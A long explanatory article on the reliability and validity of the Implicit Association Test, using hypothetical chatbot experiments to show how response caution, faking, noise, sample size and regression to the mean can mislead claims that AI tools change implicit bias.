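Suppose Maya and Tom each take 100 ms longer on average to respond when women share a key with careers than in the other pairing. If the standard deviation of each person's response times is 250 ms, both have a D-score of 0.40. Only Maya's score reflects an association in the usual sense, because she finds the pairing of women with careers harder. Tom finds the two pairings equally easy, but takes longer on that one because he wants to be surer of his answer.

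An AI tool could change a group's average in the same way. In a hypothetical experiment, one group discusses recipes with a chatbot while another discusses successful women engineers. Both groups then take the gender-career IAT. People in both groups gather 250 units of evidence per second under the stereotypical pairing and 220 under the opposite one, so their associations are the same.

The recipe group needs 100 units under the stereotypical pairing and, because its members are a little nervous about making a sexist mistake, 110 under the opposite one. Their decision times are 400 and 500 ms. With a standard deviation of 250 ms, their D-score is 0.40. The engineering group has just spent ten minutes agreeing that women make good engineers and is no longer nervous, so its members need 100 units under both pairings. Their decision times are 400 and 455 ms, and with the same standard deviation,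 their D-score is 0.22.

If individual D-scores have a standard deviation of 0.35, as they did in the online data on gender and career, the groups differ by a Cohen's d of about 0.5, a medium effect. The researchers could report that the chatbot had weakened an implicit stereotype when it had only made people less careful.

A conversation about discrimination could also hide a real weakening of the association by making people more anxious, and therefore more cautious, about the opposite pairing. Simply being in a hurry affects the score less. If people lower their threshold under both pairings, this shrinks both the gap between the pairings and the variability by which researchers divide it.

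Researchers can check for changes in how cautiously people respond by modelling errors and response times together. Röhner and Lai (2021), in *A diffusion model approach for understanding the impact of 17 interventions*, did this for attempts to change scores on the race IAT. A study that reports only D-scores can't rule out differences in caution. For instance, such differences could have produced the age differences that Kiritchenko and colleagues reported.

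### Shortcuts and faking

In the combined blocks, participants have to follow one rule for names or pictures and another for words. Some simplify the task, which psychologists call recoding. In the test on flowers and insects, for example, they can ignore the four categories and press one key for anything nice and the other for anything nasty. This works under only one of the pairings, so participants who do it respond faster there than under the other pairing, where they have to follow both rules.

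This shortcut reflects an attitude, because it depends on liking flowers more than insects, but other shortcuts do not. *On the Death of Implicit Association Tests (IATs)*, an editorial, lists several influences of this kind. For example, unfamiliar names and unpleasant words may both stand out, so a participant can press one key for whatever stands out without disliking people with unfamiliar names. Words that fit more than one category cause a similar problem. If the career words included "nurse", which many people also connect with women, the score would partly depend on that choice of word.

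In *Twenty Years After Implicit Association Test*, Jin, Shiomura and colleagues (2022) cite recoding as one reason why the test explains people's behavior less well than researchers hoped. The effect of recoding is hard to see in a D-score, although some models can separate several processes. Wilson et al. (2025), a different team from the one that ran the hiring experiment, published a tutorial on one family of such models, using the IAT as an example.

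AI output could give test-takers a new shortcut. Someone who has just looked at twenty generated pictures of women in laboratories may briefly treat women and science as one category, "things from the pictures". This would make them faster at pairing women with science on a test of gender and science. Whether this counts as a change in association is partly a matter of definition, but the effect might well fade once the person forgot the pictures.

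People can also change their scores on purpose. A participant who averages 700 ms under the easy pairing and 800 ms under the hard one can bring the D-score close to zero by waiting a tenth of a second before each response under the easy one. The standard exclusion rules would not catch this, because they apply only to extremely slow or fast responses. To fake a score, participants have to realise that speed matters and notice which pairing they find easier. Many people taking the test for the first time may not, but anyone who has read about the IAT can work it out.

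A small number of fakers can affect a comparison between groups. If 20 people out of 100 lower their scores from 0.40 to zero while the others stay at 0.40, the group's mean falls to 0.32. With the same standard deviation as before, this is a Cohen's d of about 0.2. Participants who have just read an AI's arguments against sexism can guess what the researchers hope to find, and can still help produce it on the IAT. Demand effects are therefore possible on indirect measures too, although producing one takes more skill than changing a questionnaire answer. Someone who deliberately slows down should also look unusually cautious, or unusually slow to press the keys, under the stereotypical pairing.

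### Whether people know their own associations

If a chatbot does change an association, a headline may call the change "unconscious", but the IAT does not measure awareness. Project Implicit defines an implicit stereotype as one that is relatively inaccessible to "conscious awareness and/or control", which includes stereotypes people are aware of but cannot control. For example, people may know that they associate men with science and still be unable to stop the association from slowing their responses.

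Researchers have tested whether people are aware of their implicit attitudes by asking them to predict their own IAT results. *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* (Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, 2024) combined 17 studies from Canada, the United States and Germany. Before taking five IATs about different pairs of social groups, participants predicted their score on each. In all 17 studies, they could predict the pattern of their results. The average correlation between one person's predictions and scores was 0.56 after a statistical correction. It was 0.61 in laboratory studies and 0.37 online.

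Goedderz and her colleagues found that knowing how most people score could not fully explain participants' predictions. They conclude that people are largely aware of what the test measures. *Further Evidence for Awareness of Implicit Attitudes* (2025) also reports accurate predictions for other indirect measures. The researcher who made the original discovery ran or closely supervised all 17 studies, which is one reason for caution about them.

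People's IAT results often surprise them, even though they can predict them. Goedderz's (2023) dissertation offers a possible explanation. Participants predicted the pattern of their scores accurately but underestimated the scores themselves and described them in different terms from the official feedback. For example, someone may correctly expect a stronger preference on the age test than on the race test, and still be shocked when the feedback labels both preferences "strong".

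People who accurately predict their IAT scores may be inferring their associations from what they already know, such as their openly held opinions, rather than observing them directly. Benedek Kurdi, David Melnikoff and Adam Morris tested this in eight experiments with 6,794 participants, reported in *Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined*. They created new attitudes in the laboratory, so participants couldn't draw on a lifetime of knowledge, and made stated opinions and indirect scores move in opposite directions.

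The predictions followed the stated opinions. On a standardised scale, opinions moved by 0.59 and predictions by 0.37 in the same direction, while indirect scores moved by 0.22 in the opposite direction. Predictions were related to scores among individuals whose opinions and scores pointed the same way (0.35), but barely among those whose opinions and scores conflicted (0.06). The researchers later published the work as *Unconscious mental content in implicit evaluation*. In *The Explicit Anchor*, a 2026 preprint, Kurdi and other colleagues propose that people start from their stated attitude and adjust it.

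Kurdi is not neutral, since he chairs Project Implicit's Scientific Advisory Board. But these experiments resemble AI studies more closely than the 17 earlier ones do, because a conversation with a chatbot would also have to create or alter an association within minutes. People might well fail to notice such a change, particularly if their stated opinions stayed the same. To show that they hadn't noticed, researchers would have to ask them to predict their scores, since the IAT result alone doesn't show whether they noticed.

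### Whether the test measures something separate

Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist at the University of Toronto Mississauga, argues in *The Implicit Association Test: A Method in Search of a Construct* that the IAT is mostly a noisy measure of the same attitudes people report when asked. He therefore disputes that it measures "hidden" attitudes that differ from the ones people express.

His case rests on comparing several measures of the same attitudes. If indirect tests share access to something that questions miss, then two indirect tests should agree with each other better than either agrees with people's answers. Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, gives these correlations for the IAT and evaluative priming, in which people judge words as good or bad just after seeing a picture:

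| Topic | Self-rating and IAT | Self-rating and priming | IAT and priming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Political orientation | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Self-esteem | 0.13 | −0.05 | 0.02 |

In every row, the IAT agrees more closely with self-ratings than with priming. Schimmack therefore attributes the low correlations between IAT scores and stated attitudes to measurement error. In *Reply to Vianello, Bar-Anan, Kurdi, Ratliff, and Cunningham* (2020), a post on his blog Replication Index, he estimates that at most 20 per cent of the variation in race IAT scores reflects racial attitudes, and that self-reports capture most or all of that share.

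Michelangelo Vianello and Yoav Bar-Anan, whose data Schimmack had reanalysed, reply in *Can the Implicit Association Test Measure Automatic Judgment?* that other defensible statistical models of the same data give different results. They accept that the IAT's validation is incomplete, but consider the test the best available candidate for measuring automatic judgment in individuals. In the earlier *A Multitrait-Multimethod Validation of the Implicit Association Test*, Nosek and Smyth found that separate implicit and explicit factors described the answers of 287 people on up to seven topics better than single factors did.

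Kurdi, Ratliff and Cunningham accept more of Schimmack's findings. They reply in *Can the Implicit Association Test Serve as a Valid Measure* (2021) that many theories allow direct and indirect measures to draw on the same underlying attitude. They argue that the IAT is useful because it shows how that attitude operates when people have little intention or control. Schimmack responds that nobody has explained why researchers shouldn't then use self-ratings, which are cheaper.

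Greenwald and Banaji avoid part of the dispute by using "implicit" to mean only that the measurement is indirect. Schimmack objects that they once presented the IAT as a way to see a part of the mind that questions can't reach, and now say only that it measures the strength of associations. He compares this to saying that a thermometer measures the expansion of mercury, which is true but leaves out what the thermometer is for. Their narrower definition is easier to defend, but it doesn't support a headline about unconscious prejudice.

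A joint project by researchers with opposing views did not settle the matter. *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (2026) studied White Americans with two types of IAT and two other indirect tests. Its main model gave a correlation of 0.41 between implicit and explicit attitudes, which suggests that they are related but distinct. But Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025) points out that one of the other tests, evaluative priming, shared less than 1 per cent of its variation with the model's implicit factor. The factor therefore consisted mainly of whatever the two IATs had in common, which could simply be skill at that kind of sorting.

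With a different assumption, Schimmack gets a correlation of 0.74 between the two kinds of attitude, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.92. This range still excludes 1, so the two would not be identical. But a model with only one attitude also fits the data well if it allows for similarities between tasks, so we can't tell from these data which interpretation is right.

In experiments designed to change attitudes, Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris moved people's stated opinions in one direction and their indirect scores, on both the IAT and evaluative priming, in the other. Random error in measuring a single attitude would not produce that result, which suggests that indirect tests can detect something people's answers miss, at least for newly learned attitudes. The result does not show that differences between people's scores on the race or gender IAT also reflect something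 their answers miss.

### Choosing another indirect measure

Researchers who worry about the IAT's weaknesses can choose among several other tasks, each of which gives up something in return.

| Measure | What participants do | Advantage over the IAT | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-category IAT | Sort one group, such as women, together with two kinds of word | Shows which group's associations changed | Response caution and recoding can still affect it |
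| Evaluative priming | Judge words as good or bad just after a picture appears | People don't sort the pictures, so shortcuts are harder | Small time differences, and little agreement with other tasks |
| Affect misattribution procedure | Say whether an unfamiliar symbol is pleasant just after a picture appears | The score doesn't depend on speed | People may rate the picture on purpose |

The single-category IAT can help show which of the associations behind a standard IAT score has changed. However, Jost (2019), in *The IAT Is Dead, Long Live the IAT*, defends the standard test as technically superior to the single-category version and several other variants.

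Two less common tasks address the same weaknesses. In the implicit relational assessment procedure, people answer "true" or "false" to pairs such as "flower" and "pleasant", usually within two seconds. Each of the four combinations gets its own score (Regaço, Harte and colleagues, 2025, *Reflecting upon Similarities and Differences*). The function acquisition speed test resembles an IAT but measures how quickly people learn to press the correct keys, with three seconds for each response. The time limits leave people less room to be cautious, but still some.

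The affect misattribution procedure relies on people mistaking their reaction to a picture for a reaction to the symbol that follows. Participants who show larger effects also report being more influenced by the picture, so critics suspect that some are rating the picture instead of the symbol. Kurdi, Melnikoff and colleagues (2023), in *The Affect Misattribution Procedure (AMP) Measures Evaluations without Intention or Awareness*, found the same correlation in seven experiments with 2,350 people, but concluded that the effect does not depend on intention or awareness.

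One indirect measure is enough if researchers claim only that an AI tool changed IAT scores. If they claim that it changed an association, they need either a model that separates caution from decision ease or a second measure with a different procedure. A single-category IAT is a poor second measure because extra caution could change both scores. The affect misattribution procedure is better because it does not use response times. If the chatbot group differs from the control group in the same direction on both tasks, caution is an unlikely explanation, though participants may still have guessed the purpose of the study. If only the IAT score changes, the cause may be caution, or the second task may have been too insensitive to detect a real change in association. In the joint project on racial attitudes, the affect misattribution procedure shared only about 6 per cent of its variation with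 the implicit factor.

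## How noisy the score is and how many people a study needs

People rarely get the same IAT score twice, even when nothing has happened to them between tests. A change in someone's score after they use an AI tool therefore needs to be compared with how much scores usually change. Chance alone can change one person's score by more than the average score on the test, but it has far less effect on the averages of large groups.

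### Two kinds of reliability

Researchers estimate an IAT's reliability in two main ways. To measure internal consistency, they split each person's trials from one sitting into two parts, calculate a D-score from each, and check how well the two scores agree. A simple split uses blocks 3 and 6 for one score and blocks 4 and 7 for the other. To measure test-retest reliability, they give people the whole test twice and correlate the scores.

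*Implicit Social Cognition* (Greenwald and Lai, 2020) combined estimates of both kinds from 166 articles. The number of estimates behind each figure is in brackets.

| Measure | Internal consistency | Test-retest reliability |
|---|---|---|
| IAT | 0.80 (257) | 0.50 (58) |
| Affect misattribution procedure | 0.81 (73) | 0.52 (7) |
| Single-category IAT | 0.76 (33) | 0.25 (7) |
| Implicit relational assessment procedure | 0.60 (23) | 0.43 (5) |
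| Evaluative priming | 0.53 (21) | 0.26 (16) |

About 80 per cent of the variation in IAT scores on one occasion is systematic, and the other 20 per cent is noise from trial to trial. Only about 50 per cent of the variation carries over to another occasion, so about 30 per cent is consistent within one sitting but gone by the next. That 30 per cent could come from tiredness, a sorting strategy the person happened to adopt, how cautious they felt, or something they had just read. It would also include any short-lived effect of an AI tool.

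Slow changes in people's attitudes can't explain much of the gap between the two figures. Greenwald and colleagues point out that retest correlations are about as low when the tests are no more than two days apart as they are at the longest intervals. Carpenter, Goedderz and Lai reached a similar estimate with a different method in *Individual Differences in Implicit Bias Can Be Measured Reliably*. They gave 960 people several IATs each and found that lasting differences between people made up half of the variation in scores.

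### What two tests can show about one person

Suppose someone takes the gender-career IAT, uses a chatbot for a month and takes the test again. Their D-score has risen from 0.30 to 0.60. The typical error in a single score is the standard error of measurement:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation across people × √(1 − reliability)

With a standard deviation of 0.35 and a retest correlation of 0.5, the typical error in a single score is 0.35 × √0.5, or about 0.25. Both of the user's scores contain such an error, so the typical error in the difference between them is 0.25 × √2, or about 0.35. A change must exceed 1.96 × 0.35, or about 0.69, to fall outside the range that covers 95 per cent of chance differences.

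The user's rise of 0.30 is less than half of that. If chatbots had no effect on anyone, about 39 per cent of users would still move by at least 0.30 in either direction. About 25 in every 1,000 would rise by more than 0.69, and any of them could post screenshots of two scores that looked like convincing evidence of an effect. Two tests therefore can't show that the AI made this user more biased.

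For two tests on the same day, using the internal consistency of 0.80 instead lowers the threshold to 0.43, which is still above the average score of 0.39 on this test. This calculation assumes that whatever temporarily affects a person's score in one sitting stays the same in the next, but the low retest correlations over short intervals suggest that it doesn't.

A single person's score is also hard to interpret. Cummins and Hussey (2026), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, call these tests "not even imprecise" because psychologists have seldom worked out how precise one person's score is. They found only two earlier attempts to do this for the IAT, both on race. They estimate precision by bootstrapping. A computer draws trials at random from the ones the person completed, allowing repeats, until it has a new set of the same size. It does this 2,000 times, calculates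 a score each time and records how much the scores vary.

Using data from the Project Implicit website, they calculated the range of uncertainty around the scores at which the site used to change its verdict on a person's racial bias:

| D-score | Project Implicit's former label | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No bias | −0.38 to 0.38 |
| 0.15 | Weak | −0.21 to 0.51 |
| 0.35 | Moderate | 0.02 to 0.68 |
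| 0.65 | Strong | 0.36 to 0.94 |

The site might therefore have told someone with a moderate bias in either direction that they had none. Project Implicit has since changed its feedback, which Cummins and Hussey welcome. Even these intervals are too narrow for judging change over time, because they come from trials in one sitting and leave out differences between sittings. Calculating from the retest correlation gives a margin of about 0.49 on either side of a score, compared with 0.33 for the "moderate" score in the table.

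Switching to another indirect measure would not help, because the IAT distinguished a larger share of people's scores from zero than the other five measures Cummins and Hussey compared.

Repeating the IAT makes the score more reliable. In one set of data that Greenwald and colleagues cite, the average of eight IATs taken over two years had a retest reliability of 0.89. With eight tests before the month of chatbot use and eight after it, the threshold for a real change in one person would fall from 0.69 to about 0.24. That would require sixteen tests per person, ideally on different days. Kvam, Irving and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the reliability and validity of the IAT with a dynamic model*, warn that repeated testing gives people more chances to learn to fake their results. Greenwald and colleagues consider this a "needless concern", since participants in most studies seem to be trying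 to press the correct keys.

### Why group averages survive the noise

Suppose researchers randomly assign 800 people to discuss either women engineers or recipes with a chatbot, then test everyone once. Each score is as noisy as before, but some people score too high and others too low, so the errors largely cancel out in the mean for a group of 400. The standard error of each group's mean is 0.35 ÷ √400, or 0.0175, and the difference between the means has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 0.05. A study of this size can therefore detect a shift of 0.07, which would be too small to see in any one person.

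The errors cancel only if they are unrelated to the group a person is in. If the engineering group took the test at home late at night and the recipe group took it in a quiet laboratory, recruiting more people would make the estimate more precise but leave it biased. The same problem arises if a tool makes one group more cautious.

Noise does not change the expected difference between groups in D-score units, but it makes Cohen's d smaller, because d divides that difference by the spread of scores and noise adds to the spread:

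observed d = d without measurement error × √reliability

A reliability of 0.5 shrinks d by about 29 per cent. In the chatbot experiment, a shift of 0.07 gives an observed d of 0.20, but would give 0.28 if the researchers could measure lasting differences between people without error. On a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.9, the same underlying effect would have a d of about 0.27. Journalists could then report that the AI had changed stated attitudes more than hidden ones, when the two measures differed only in reliability.

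Reliability can be low even when errors are small. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people, so it falls when people are alike. If a shopkeeper weighs fifty identical bags of sugar on a good scale, the readings have a reliability of zero because all the variation between them is error. The same scale would still show if someone took 100 grams out of every bag.

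Experimental psychologists prefer tasks that produce much the same effect in nearly everyone, because the average effect is then easy to see, but ranking individuals requires tasks on which people's scores differ. Urban, Koch and Rothermund argue in *The Implicit Association Test and its Difficulty(ies)* that something like this affects the IAT. In data from 127,259 participants on 95 attitude IATs, tests with an average score near zero captured more of the real differences between people and were more closely related to what people said about their attitudes. A test on which almost everybody scores well above zero can therefore be good at comparing two randomly assigned groups even if it is poor at comparing two individuals.

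### How many people a study needs

Researchers usually want a study to have at least 80 per cent power, meaning that if the effect is real and as large as they expect, four out of five such studies would find it statistically significant. For two equal groups that each take the test once, the required number is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The 2 is there because chance affects the averages of both groups. The D-score shifts in the table below are based on an assumed standard deviation of 0.35. The last column is for studies in which everyone also takes an IAT beforehand, with an assumed correlation of 0.5 between the two tests.

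| Cohen's d | Shift in mean D-score | People per group, no pretest | People per group, with pretest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.175 | 63 | 47 |
| 0.3 | 0.105 | 175 | 130 |
| 0.2 | 0.07 | 390 | 295 |
| 0.1 | 0.035 | 1,570 | 1,180 |

A study needs four times as many people to detect an effect half as large. These figures include only participants with usable data, so researchers must recruit more people than the figures show.

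A study that is too small can miss an effect or, worse, exaggerate it. Suppose the true d is 0.2 and researchers test 50 people per group. They have about a 17 per cent chance of a significant result, which requires an observed d of roughly 0.4. If they publish only significant results, they will report an effect at least twice as large as the real one. A striking result from a small study of chatbot users is therefore weak evidence that the effect is large.

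A non-significant result can also mislead. If their four groups were equal, Kiritchenko and colleagues would have had 310 people in each. A comparison of two groups that size has only about a 24 per cent chance of detecting a d of 0.1. Showing that a chatbot affects older people differently from younger people takes even more data, because researchers have to compare two effects, each estimated from only part of the sample. If the age groups are equal in size, detecting a difference of 0.2 between their effects takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of 0.2, or about 1,570 per group.

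A pretest reduces the number of people a study needs because it lets researchers account for some of the differences that already existed between people. If they use a regression to adjust the second score for the first, the number falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between the two tests. At a correlation of 0.5, they need 1 − 0.5², or 75 per cent, of the original number. Subtracting the first score from the second gives no reduction at this correlation, because the noise in the first score cancels out the benefit.

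A pretest reduces the number of people a study needs but increases the number of tests. For a d of 0.2, a study needs 390 people per group taking one test each, or 295 taking two, for a total of 590 tests per group. Participants who take a pretest also learn what the study is about before they use the AI. Researchers could instead give everyone two IATs afterwards and average the scores. If those two tests also correlate at 0.5 and the tool affects both equally, this reduces the required number of people by the same quarter without revealing the subject in advance. But if the effect fades within minutes, the second test will partly miss it.

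### Before-and-after studies without a control group

If a study tests a few hundred users before and after a conversation with a chatbot but has no comparison group, the average change may have come from taking the test twice.

People's first IAT tends to give a more extreme score than later ones. According to Greenwald and colleagues, nobody fully understands why, though beginners may be slower in the combined blocks, particularly under the pairing they find harder. Suppose practice alone lowers the average score from 0.40 to 0.34. In a study of 300 users, the standard error of the average change is about 0.02, so this fall would be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.003), and the researchers would wrongly conclude that the chatbot had reduced implicit bias. If the chatbot also raised scores by 0.06, the two effects would cancel and the chatbot would look harmless.

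Greenwald and colleagues recommend either including a control group that takes both tests without the treatment or giving everyone an extra IAT, which can be on another topic, before the study begins. If the control group's score also falls by 0.06, researchers can see that the chatbot made no difference.

Regression to the mean is a separate problem, and it appears when researchers pick people out by their first score. Somebody with a very high score probably has a fairly strong association and also had some bad luck on the day. The association will still be there at the next test, but the bad luck probably won't. If practice has no effect, the best prediction is:

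expected second score = group mean + retest correlation × (first score − group mean)

A company might offer a "debiasing" chatbot to everyone who scores above 0.65 on the gender-career test. If scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.35, about 23 per cent of people qualify, and their average score is 0.85. When they retake the test, their average will be about 0.62 even if the chatbot has no effect. This drop of 0.23 is about three times the shift of 0.07 in the earlier experiment.

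People with unusually low scores tend to score higher on a retest for the same reason. A before-and-after study can therefore seem to show that an AI tool helps the most biased users and harms the least biased ones, even when the tool has no effect on either group. An extra practice test at the start doesn't solve this problem if researchers still choose people by a single later score. They need a control group chosen in the same way.

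### Whether better scoring can reduce the noise

Some researchers think the D-score is mostly at fault, rather than the test itself. In their abstract, Kvam and colleagues attribute the IAT's unreliability "almost entirely" to the methods used to analyse it, and report a retest reliability of around 0.80 to 0.90 for their own model's estimates.

Part of their argument is that subtraction makes the score less reliable. A person who is slow under one pairing is usually slow under the other, so subtracting one time from the other removes much of what is stable about the person and keeps the errors of both. If two measures each have a reliability of 0.65 and correlate at 0.60, their difference has a reliability of (0.65 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60), or about 0.13. Kvam and colleagues found a similar drop when they applied an ordinary diffusion model to an IAT on introversion. Their estimates of how cautious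 people were under each pairing had retest correlations of 0.64 and 0.66, but the difference between the two had a retest correlation of 0.11.

Their alternative, the geometric similarity model, treats each pair of categories as a line in an imaginary space instead of subtracting one pairing from the other. On the race test, one line runs from Black to White and another from bad to good. If the lines are at right angles, race and goodness are unrelated in that person's mind. The further one line leans towards the other, the more a White face also pushes the person towards the key for "good". That push speeds up correct answers under one pairing and slows them under the other, so a single number, the similarity, accounts for the difference between them. The model separately estimates caution, non-decision time and the ease of recognising faces or words. It uses errors as well as response times,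 and it includes the single-task blocks that the D-score leaves out.

Kvam and colleagues tested the model on data from people who had taken the same IAT twice, one to two months apart. For the number that represents associations, the results are less impressive than the abstract:

| Test | D-score | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Introversion | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Race | 0.46 | 0.56 |

Both are improvements, but part of the model's advantage may come from the method of calculation. The D-score figures are plain correlations, whereas the model analysed both sessions together and allowed for the noise in each. On the race test, response caution was the estimate that reached the advertised range, at 0.86. An improvement from 0.46 to 0.56 also does little to support claims about individuals, because one person's result would still have to change by about 1.8 standard deviations to stand out from chance,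 compared with about 2.0 for the D-score.

*Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes* (Elder, Wilson and Calanchini, 2024) gives a less encouraging picture. It analyses six datasets in which a total of 2,036 people took the race IAT twice, either within a single browser session or up to two years apart. It applies two models that use only people's errors to separate their associations from their ability to work out the correct key.

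| What the models estimate | Agreement between the two occasions |
|---|---|
| Working out the correct key | 0.44 to 0.52 |
| Associations | 0.10 to 0.32 |

On the scale the team used, the accuracy-oriented processes were "fair" and the associations "poor". The team suggests that associations may really vary with the situation, or that they may be stable but hard to measure.

To help choose between these explanations, the team simulated answers from each person's estimates, refitted the models and checked whether they got the same estimates back. The original and recovered estimates correlated at 0.80 to 0.87 for the accuracy-oriented processes but only 0.46 to 0.59 for associations, below the team's threshold of 0.70, so noise is a plausible explanation. In the largest dataset, however, the correlations for associations were much higher, at 0.63 to 0.83, and the agreement between occasions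 was still only 0.10 to 0.28. Elder and colleagues take this as a sign that associations depend on context. But the people in that dataset took both tests in the same browser session, when their surroundings can hardly have changed, so taking the first test may itself have altered how they approached the second.

The two teams disagree partly because only Kvam and colleagues' model uses response times. Most people make few errors on an IAT, so a model that ignores response times has little data for estimating associations. Kvam and colleagues' higher figures may therefore be the better guide. But in both analyses of the race test, the most stable part of a person's performance was either their caution or their ability to work out the correct key, not their associations. A new scoring method could make the overall score more repeatable by capturing more of that caution or ability, without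 measuring hidden attitudes any better.

Better scoring would help a randomised study but is not essential. If reducing error raised the score's reliability from 0.5 to 0.8, and the AI tool's effect on associations stayed the same, the study would need about 245 people per group instead of 390 to detect an effect that currently measures d = 0.2.

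## Whether a changed score means changed behaviour

Suppose a sound study with 400 people per group finds that a chatbot lowered the average D-score on the gender-career IAT by 0.07. This result does not yet show that anyone will hire or promote people differently. For that to follow, IAT scores must correlate with behaviour, and changing the scores must also change behaviour. Many studies have examined the correlation, and researchers disagree mainly about how weak it is.

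### Three estimates of the link

Most of the evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Each study reports a correlation between people's scores and something they did or judged, such as how far they sat from a Black stranger. If the correlation is 0.10 and both measures follow a bell curve, then in about 53 per cent of pairs of people, the person with the higher IAT score also discriminates more, compared with 50 per cent by chance. At a correlation of 0.27, the figure is about 59 per cent.

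The earliest of the three main meta-analyses, by Greenwald and colleagues in 2009, pooled 122 reports on subjects including race, shopping, drug use and close relationships. The average correlation with behaviour, judgements and bodily reactions was 0.274 for IAT scores and 0.361 for explicit measures. For behaviour between Black and White people, however, the IAT averaged 0.236 and explicit measures only 0.117, perhaps because people give more guarded answers on sensitive topics. Across all the reports, each type of measure predicted something that the other did not.

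*Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) looked only at race and ethnicity. The average correlation with the outcomes studied was 0.14 for the IAT and 0.12 for explicit measures. For race, the two together accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 per cent of the variation in discrimination, and neither explained more than 2 per cent beyond what the other did. The IAT correlated best with brain activity, at 0.42, but this figure came from only eight small samples, and brain activity isn't behaviour. For subtle behaviour such as posture and facial expressions, the average correlation was 0.07, and the confidence interval included zero. Many theorists had expected hidden attitudes to show up in these small reactions, which people control poorly.

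The largest of the three is Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018), *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*. The team included Greenwald and Banaji, so its low average correlation of 0.10 did not come from critics of the test. In a statistical model that corrects for measurement error, the IAT had a unique association of 0.14 with behaviour, and explicit measures had one of 0.11. Kurdi and colleagues call both figures tentative because only a fifth of the studies reported the internal consistency of their indirect measures, and the team had to fill in plausible values for the rest.

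| Meta-analysis | Subject | Reports | Participants | IAT and behaviour | Explicit measures and behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwald and colleagues, 2009 | Nine areas of life | 122 | 14,900 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Oswald and colleagues, 2013 | Race and ethnicity | 46 | 5,433 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Kurdi and colleagues, 2018 | All social groups | 217 | 36,071 | 0.10 | 0.15 for attitudes, 0.08 for stereotypes |

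### Why the averages differ

Subject matter explains some of the drop. If we count only behaviour towards social groups, the 2009 average falls from 0.27 to about 0.22. *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test Can Have Societally Large Effects* (Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek, 2015) attributes most of the remaining gap, between 0.22 and 0.14, to different rules about which correlations to include.

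In 2009, Greenwald's team included a correlation only if theory or the original researchers gave a reason to expect one. For example, one study used two IATs, one linking race with athletics or academic work and the other linking race with good or bad. The team expected only the first to predict how people judged a Black person's academic ability, so they left out the correlation for the second. Oswald's team included both because they accepted any outcome that arguably measured discrimination.

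The 100 correlations that both teams used in the same form averaged 0.26. Another 52 that the 2009 rules would have excluded averaged 0.03. When Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek applied the 2009 rules to the 2013 data, the average rose to 0.18, which did not differ significantly from 0.22.

Both rules can bias the average. Including irrelevant pairs pulls it below what a well-chosen test could achieve. Leaving out pairs that nobody expected to correlate can push it too high, because researchers may form their expectations after seeing the results. It is hard to decide which pairs are relevant, as the dispute over behaviour towards White people shows. Oswald's team included 33 correlations between race IATs and such behaviour, which averaged −0.02. Researchers seldom expect these correlations, but Greenwald and colleagues concede that they have no strong theoretical reason for this. A race IAT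 score depends as much on reactions to White people as on reactions to Black people, so the near-zero average counts against the usual account of what the test measures.

Kurdi's team had the broadest rules. They even kept a study that tried to predict smoking from race attitudes. They then checked how the average changed as they narrowed the selection:

| Studies included | Average correlation | People needed to detect it |
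|---|---|---|
| All | 0.10 | 782 |
| Those mainly about the link between scores and behaviour | 0.13 | 461 |
| Of these, those with a standard test that closely matched the behaviour | 0.23 | 145 |
| Of these, those that also used opposite attributes and compared behaviour towards two groups | 0.37 | 54 |

The pattern makes sense because an IAT compares two groups, so it should predict a choice between a man and a woman better than a rating of one woman. The median study had only 40 participants, and Kurdi and colleagues write that many of the studies "should never have been undertaken".

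However, the correlation of 0.37 is a best case. It has a confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.54 and comes from 13 studies, which the team selected for features it had already linked to higher correlations. Some researchers may also have made behaviour the main subject of a paper only after finding a correlation. When a coder who didn't know the results rated how well each test matched the behaviour, the match no longer made a significant difference to the correlation.

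### Newer and larger comparisons

Later work gives similar figures. Axt, Buttrick and Feng's *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* covered more than 100,000 participants and 250 outcomes. The IAT's average correlation with these outcomes was 0.079, slightly below the single-category IAT's 0.098 and well above evaluative priming's 0.028.

The joint project by defenders and critics, *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes*, also tested 2,114 White Americans on four laboratory tasks designed to reveal discrimination. After correction for measurement error, explicit measures explained about 45 per cent of the variation in discrimination, and indirect measures explained about a further 2.5 per cent. Schimmack notes on Replication Index that raw IAT scores, without this correction, would predict even less,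 and that the tasks are only loosely connected to hiring, policing or health care.

Even the 2.5 per cent may not reflect a separate hidden attitude. In *On the predictive power of implicit measures of racial attitudes*, Feraco (2025) simulated 1,000 people whose behaviour depended on a single attitude, with one explicit and one implicit measure of it. Both measures were noisy, and neither was linked to behaviour except through that attitude. Both still predicted behaviour significantly when analysed together, with coefficients of 0.19 and 0.10. Because their errors differed, the two measures together predicted behaviour better than either did alone.

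Feraco then added a general racial attitude to the joint project's model, and the implicit factor no longer significantly predicted discrimination. This reanalysis is less convincing than his simulation because the model, as he wrote it, has eight unknowns but only six variances and covariances among the implicit, explicit and discrimination factors to estimate them from. Many different sets of coefficients would fit equally well.

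### Small correlations and large numbers

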